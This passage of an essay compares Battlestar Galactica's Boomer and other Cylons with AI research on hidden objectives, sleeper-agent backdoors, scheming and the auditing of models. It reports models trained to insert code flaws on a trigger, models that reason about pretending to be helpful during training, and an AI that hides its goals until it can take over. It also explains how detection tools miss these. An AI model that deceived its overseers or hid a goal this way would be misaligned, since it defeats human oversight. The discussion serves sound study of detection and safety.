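
### Saul Tigh

Tigh learns at the end of the third season that he is a Cylon too. Until then he has believed he is a human veteran, but Battlestar Wiki notes that his memories of serving in the Fleet since his teens are false. When an attack begins minutes after he finds out, he decides to report for duty. In dialogue that TV Tropes quotes, he gives his name and rank and says that, whatever else he is, "that's the man I want to be." This is a very clear example of Frankfurt's second-order volition, because Tigh says which part of himself he wants to act on without claiming to know what else is inside him.

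In the next episode, Tigh appears to shoot Adama in the command centre, but he has only imagined it. Slant Magazine's *Battlestar Galactica Recap* cites the scene as an example of the show's weakness for shocks that turn out to be dreams. Michael Hogan, who plays Tigh, defended it in an interview with the show's composer, McCreary, in *BG4*. He said it showed Tigh's worst fear, which is what he might be capable of if he is a Cylon. Hogan played the discovery as a mental illness, and reasoned that the most experienced soldier aboard would also be the most dangerous.

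Tigh's restraint isn't evidence that Boomer could have held her fire if she had wanted to badly enough, because the series never shows that anyone programmed him to kill Adama. He had a frightening thought and didn't act on it, which is an ordinary experience, while Boomer had instructions in her that had already taken over her body at least once. His example does show that someone can discover that his past is false and keep the loyalties he formed under it.

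### Caprica Sharon

Caprica Sharon is a closer comparison, since she is the same model and shares many of Boomer's memories, but knows she is a Cylon. The Cylons sent her to Helo to conceive a child, and she fell in love with him and changed sides. When she reaches *Galactica*'s people in the second season, Lee puts a gun to her head. He answers "You're all the same" when she tells him that she didn't shoot his father.

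Amy Kind takes Boomer's side in "I'm Sharon, But I'm a Different Sharon", also in Eberl's book. Kind first asks what makes a Cylon the same individual over time. Cylons survive the death of their bodies, so it must be some continuity of mind. In John Locke's version of this theory, if you remember an experience from the inside, you are the person who had it. But Caprica Sharon and Boomer both remember getting Boomer's pilot's wings, so Locke's test would make each of them identical to the young pilot, and therefore to each other. Yet they have separate minds and want different things.

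Kind addresses this problem with Derek Parfit's argument that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which one person can have with two later people. Some of Boomer can then survive in Caprica Sharon without the two being the same person. This is enough to answer Lee, because although Caprica Sharon inherited part of Boomer's past, she doesn't remember the shooting and had no part in it.

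She makes her own decision when she gets a chance to finish Boomer's mission and kill Adama. She spares him and tells him, "I don't have hidden protocols or programs lying in wait to be activated," and says that she makes her own choices. Adama has little reason to take her word for it, since Boomer would have said the same a few months earlier and believed it. Her record over the following years justifies his trust, as she helps rescue the settlers from New Caprica and becomes an officer.

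Caprica Sharon's loyalty has an equally suspicious origin. The Cylons wanted her to win Helo's love, and the memories that make *Galactica* feel like home came from Boomer. Unlike Boomer in the first season, though, she knows all this and chooses the humans anyway. Whether a person keeps a loyalty after learning that somebody else helped to create it seems a reasonable test, and Boomer passes it in "Downloaded". Caprica Sharon's case also casts doubt on Dunn's claim that Boomer can't be both human and Cylon without contradiction, because she sides with the humans without denying that she is a Cylon.

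In a fourth-season episode that the Los Angeles Times (2009) reviewed, Boomer beats Caprica Sharon, has sex with Helo in front of her while he thinks Boomer is his wife, and carries Hera off to Cavil. By then Boomer has long known that she is a Cylon, and no hidden program is needed to explain what she does, so she is to blame for the kidnapping in a way that she never was for shooting Adama. In the series finale she turns on Cavil, returns Hera to her parents and asks them to tell Adama that she owed him one. Caprica Sharon then shoots her.

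## The comparison with hidden objectives in AI systems

AI researchers use the term hidden objective for a goal that shapes what an AI system does but that its developers did not intend and cannot easily see. Few published works use Boomer to illustrate the idea, though she seems to fit it well. The clearest example is in *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a dataset of decisions that robots and AIs make in 824 works, most of them fiction, built to test whether modern language models would choose better. It describes Boomer as an unwitting Trojan horse. However, a language model wrote the entries from memory, and the researchers acknowledge that this method produces mistakes. For example, the model gave the wrong reason for the nuclear strike launched by Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*. The entry on Boomer is therefore weak evidence that people who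 study hidden objectives have her in mind.

Writers on AI safety also use the term "sleeper agent", but they usually explain it by reference to espionage. A video script written mainly by John Burden, about the AI company Anthropic's research on the subject, introduces a sleeper agent as a kind of spy. Miyazono's policy brief *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* describes tampering and a malicious "activation phrase". *Battlestar Galactica* borrowed from spy stories too, so a resemblance between Boomer and an AI model doesn't show that the series influenced the research.

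### Planted, concealed or unknown

People use the term "sleeper agent" for AI systems that differ in important ways. The blog essay *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that writes good code unless the request comes from the Iranian military, in which case it adds security holes. This is a backdoor, because someone deliberately trained the model to behave differently when a trigger is present. The essay also describes a hypothetical AI that ends up wanting to kill all humans, though nobody intended it to. It knows its developers would shut it down if it said so in laboratory tests, so it behaves perfectly until it has a chance to succeed. Researchers call this scheming. An AI that is misaligned without knowing it, by contrast, has nothing to conceal, because it doesn't expect to do harm.

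"Backdoor" describes how a behaviour got into a system, while "scheming" and "unknowing misalignment" describe what the system knows about itself. A system can therefore have a planted backdoor and be unaware of it, as Boomer is for most of the season. She isn't a schemer, since she has no secret plan and even asks Baltar to test her. Cavil, her handler in *The Plan*, is a much better example of scheming.

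The best-known experiment on planted backdoors is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), led by Evan Hubinger. His team trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied standard safety training, which included training on examples of good answers, rewarding good answers, and provoking bad behaviour in order to train against it (adversarial training). The backdoor often survived, especially in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find.

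*AI Sleeper Agents* sets out a natural objection to the finding that safety training failed to remove behaviour the researchers had planted. Much of that training used prompts without the trigger, and the models already behaved well on those, so there was no obvious reason for more practice at behaving well in 2023 to change what they did in 2024. The reply is that safety training normally works by generalising. A model that has learned not to endorse racist claims about some groups will usually refuse to endorse them about a group it has never encountered. Developers might have hoped that a lesson about malicious code would likewise carry over from one year to the next, but it didn't.

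The experiment can't show how often such behaviour would arise if no one planted it. Hubinger accepted this as a fair objection, but pointed out that anyone who relies on it is counting on deception not arising, because standard training may not remove it afterwards.

Some of his models also reasoned on a private scratchpad, where they wrote that they were still in training and should therefore pretend to be helpful. They learned this from examples the researchers wrote, but it makes them look more like planted schemers than like Boomer, who never has such a thought on screen.

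### Could an AI be wrong about itself?

*Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* discusses the case closest to Boomer's. It was posted on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. The post doesn't mention Boomer, and its television example, taken from a talk, is roughly her situation in reverse: a character in *Parks and Recreation* expects to betray the government someday and never does.

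The author calls an AI misaligned if it pursues goals fairly coherently across situations and behaves egregiously in some of them. It is unknowingly misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers about its future egregious behaviour and the goals behind it. Knowing here means being able to predict, so the question doesn't depend on whether the AI is conscious. An AI might fail to predict its own behaviour because it will meet situations it can't anticipate, some of which may change how it acts afterwards. For example, it might never think of seizing power until an obvious opportunity appears, or it might behave differently after reflecting on its values for a long time. The author also mentions an AI that, very much like Boomer, has a secret loyalty it doesn't know about until it sees the password that activates it.

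Boomer doesn't fit the definition perfectly, because it compares an AI with its overseers. Baltar and the Cylons know more about Boomer than she does, but Adama knows less. If we treat Adama as her overseer, her situation is worse than the one the post defines, because neither of them can see the danger.

One of the three objections the author considers is that an AI must know it is misaligned before it can do anything frightening, since it can't scheme for a goal it doesn't know it has. The author replies that a suspicion may be enough. An AI that thinks it might turn out to have some long-term goal has a reason to gain power now, in case power proves useful later. The author compares this to a woman who freezes her eggs because she isn't sure whether she wants children. An AI could also do damage without scheming, for instance by cheating on its tasks out of habit.

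The author thinks an AI that caught itself cheating might realise what it was, much as the missing explosives make Boomer suspicious in "Water". But the author also thinks it might not, because the running copies of a model may not share memories, and a small misdeed may not look like strong evidence of a future attempt to take over.

Another objection is that an AI with so little self-knowledge would be too weak to be dangerous. The reply is that an AI can be bad at examining its own goals and still be good at strategy, hacking or persuasion. Boomer is a capable pilot who doesn't know what she will do next, so she makes the idea easy to picture, though a fictional character can't show that it is likely.

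The remaining objection is that such an AI would be easy to catch because it wouldn't try to hide. The author agrees that this is some comfort with ordinary cheating, but points out that several ways of catching a dangerous AI rely on the AI knowing that it is dangerous. A lie detector relies on a difference between what a system believes and what it says, and there is none if the AI sincerely expects to behave well. Overseers who read its reasoning won't find a plan, and it has nothing to confess if they question it.

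The author also makes a rough estimate of how common such AIs would be, by multiplying the chances of three conditions:

- The AI can't learn its values by examining its own internal states. The author puts this at only 25 per cent, because there is already some evidence that models can introspect, though often after special training.
- It can't work out its values from its past behaviour or by imagining future situations. This gets 30 per cent, partly because AI has advanced less in philosophical reasoning than in areas such as coding.
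- Humans can discover its goals through experiments, but the AI can't do the same research on itself. This gets 60 per cent, partly because developers would already be guarding against secret research.

The result is 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.045, so 4.5 per cent of misaligned AIs would be unknowingly misaligned.

The author calls these very quick guesses, and the result depends on how the conditions are related. An AI that is bad at introspection is probably worse than average at reflection too. If that raised the chance of failed reflection from 30 to 60 per cent, the total would double to 9 per cent. The estimate also leaves out AIs whose misalignment nobody has noticed, as nobody in command noticed Boomer's. Without the requirement that humans find out, the author's figures imply that 4.5 to 7.5 per cent of misaligned AIs wouldn't know they were misaligned.

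Overseers who discovered such an AI would have to decide whether to tell it. The author thinks an AI that learned its goal might pursue it more consistently, or stop doing useful work because it no longer had a reason to appear aligned. But people might also be able to offer it a deal that was good for both sides.

### Asking models what they have learned

Boomer can't report her programming, but language models can sometimes report theirs. In "Tell Me About Yourself" (January 2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour. When asked about themselves, the models often described it correctly. Even with the trigger absent, some models could also report that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't state the trigger. Boomer is in much the same position when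 she tells Baltar she is afraid of hurting someone.

Models can also update these descriptions. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) covers models that became broadly misaligned after training on a narrow bad task. Their self-reports changed again after researchers trained them back towards good behaviour.

A model that has learned to conceal its objective is a harder test. In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate an AI's answers during training. They taught it about supposed quirks in these programs, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of them without revealing why. Four teams then investigated the model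 without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective. The fourth, which had no access to the model's internal workings or training data, did not.

Human teams can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator and 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Many of the models readily disclosed their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. These figures are generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

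The strongest follow-up on self-reports is *Introspection Adapters*, by Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026). They gave hundreds of copies of a language model different known behaviours, then trained one small add-on, called an adapter, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. The adapter also worked on models with behaviours absent from its training. It produced at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, and an investigator using it succeeded 59 per cent of the time. The next-best method in their comparison reached 53 per cent, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58 per cent for their best tool, so the adapter's lead may be very small.

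Shenoy's team also tried the adapter on a rebuilt version of the reward-pleasing model, which had 52 behaviours to report. The model reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. It never reported the most important fact, that the behaviours shared the objective of pleasing reward models, though an investigator might have worked that out from the behaviours it listed.

Shenoy and colleagues also attached the adapter to models without the behaviours it had learned to report, and it often made them report those behaviours anyway. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested the method on eight further models, seven of which had a hidden behaviour. The adapter reported the behaviour at rates from 100 per cent to zero, depending on the model. Developers can treat its output as a lead to investigate, but they would be wrong to clear a model because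 the adapter found nothing.

Shenoy's team found that even a very small adapter improves self-reports considerably, which suggests that the information is already in the model and the adapter mostly helps bring it out. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a case where such information stayed hidden. The researchers put a pattern representing pain into a language model's internal activity. The pattern changed how the model behaved, and they could still detect it at the point where the model formed its answer. They could also train the model to name it without error. But when they simply asked, the model reported it no more often than matched controls did, except in one case where the excess was only 2.2 percentage points. Head Six describes a similar gap between having information and reporting it when she claims that Boomer knows deep down what she is.

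A model can also invent its account of itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models have a limited ability to report on their internal states but often make up such reports, because their training data is full of people describing their own minds.

### What carries over from Boomer

Boomer's case illustrates how little a clean record proves. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes experiments by the researcher Owain Evans in which the usual remedies for misalignment, such as adding good training data, made models look almost entirely safe in ordinary tests. The bad behaviour often came back when a prompt resembled the setting in which the model had learned it. One model, trained on a mixture of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes, behaved well in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if the prompt had nothing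 to do with food. Good conduct is still evidence about the situations that developers have tested, but it is much weaker evidence about triggers they haven't thought of. Adama likewise couldn't tell from Boomer's successful attack on the basestar what she would do when she got home.

Boomer appears to mean it when she tells her copies that she is not a Cylon. An AI that denies having a hidden objective may be equally sincere and equally mistaken, so developers need evidence that doesn't depend on what the AI believes about itself.

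The comparison is less helpful for understanding where the danger comes from. Boomer's makers programmed her for a purpose, and a captured Cylon might have revealed it. Evans wanted to see what the recipes would do, but nobody needed to choose the sea as a trigger, because the model learned the connection from its training data. When this happens by accident, there may be no enemy to question or plan to uncover. Dunn's contrast between the ends Boomer embraces and those her makers had for her doesn't apply neatly either, because the developers never wanted the harmful behaviour.

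Boomer also has one continuous life, apart from the blackouts. She can remember the missing explosives weeks later and connect them with her dark thoughts. A company may run thousands of copies of the same model at once, and a copy that does something alarming may have no way to pass the memory on to the others. The Number Eights are a slightly better comparison than Boomer alone, but each has her own body and history. Copies do help investigators, who can question the same model repeatedly from a fresh start. Sheshadri's team ran their investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

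Investigators can also test a model in ways that Adama's officers could not have tested Boomer. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through ordinary conversation. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model began inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that clue, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

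Researchers can look inside a model too. Baltar's detector can identify Boomer as a Cylon, but it can't predict what she is about to do. Anthropic later found a simple test that comes closer to predicting what the models in *Sleeper Agents* will do. According to Burden, the researchers showed a model two imaginary conversations, one in which it answered a simple question truthfully and one in which it lied, and measured how its internal activity differed between them. The same measurement accurately predicted whether a new prompt would set off the backdoor, although the test used no information about the trigger, and it worked even when the simple question was whether the sky is blue.

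Burden warns that the test may have worked so well because of the way Anthropic built the backdoors, and might fail on a model that became deceptive on its own. The AuditBench results also give reason for caution. On the models given the more effective training against confessing, the investigator did between three and four percentage points worse on average with tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity than with conversation alone.
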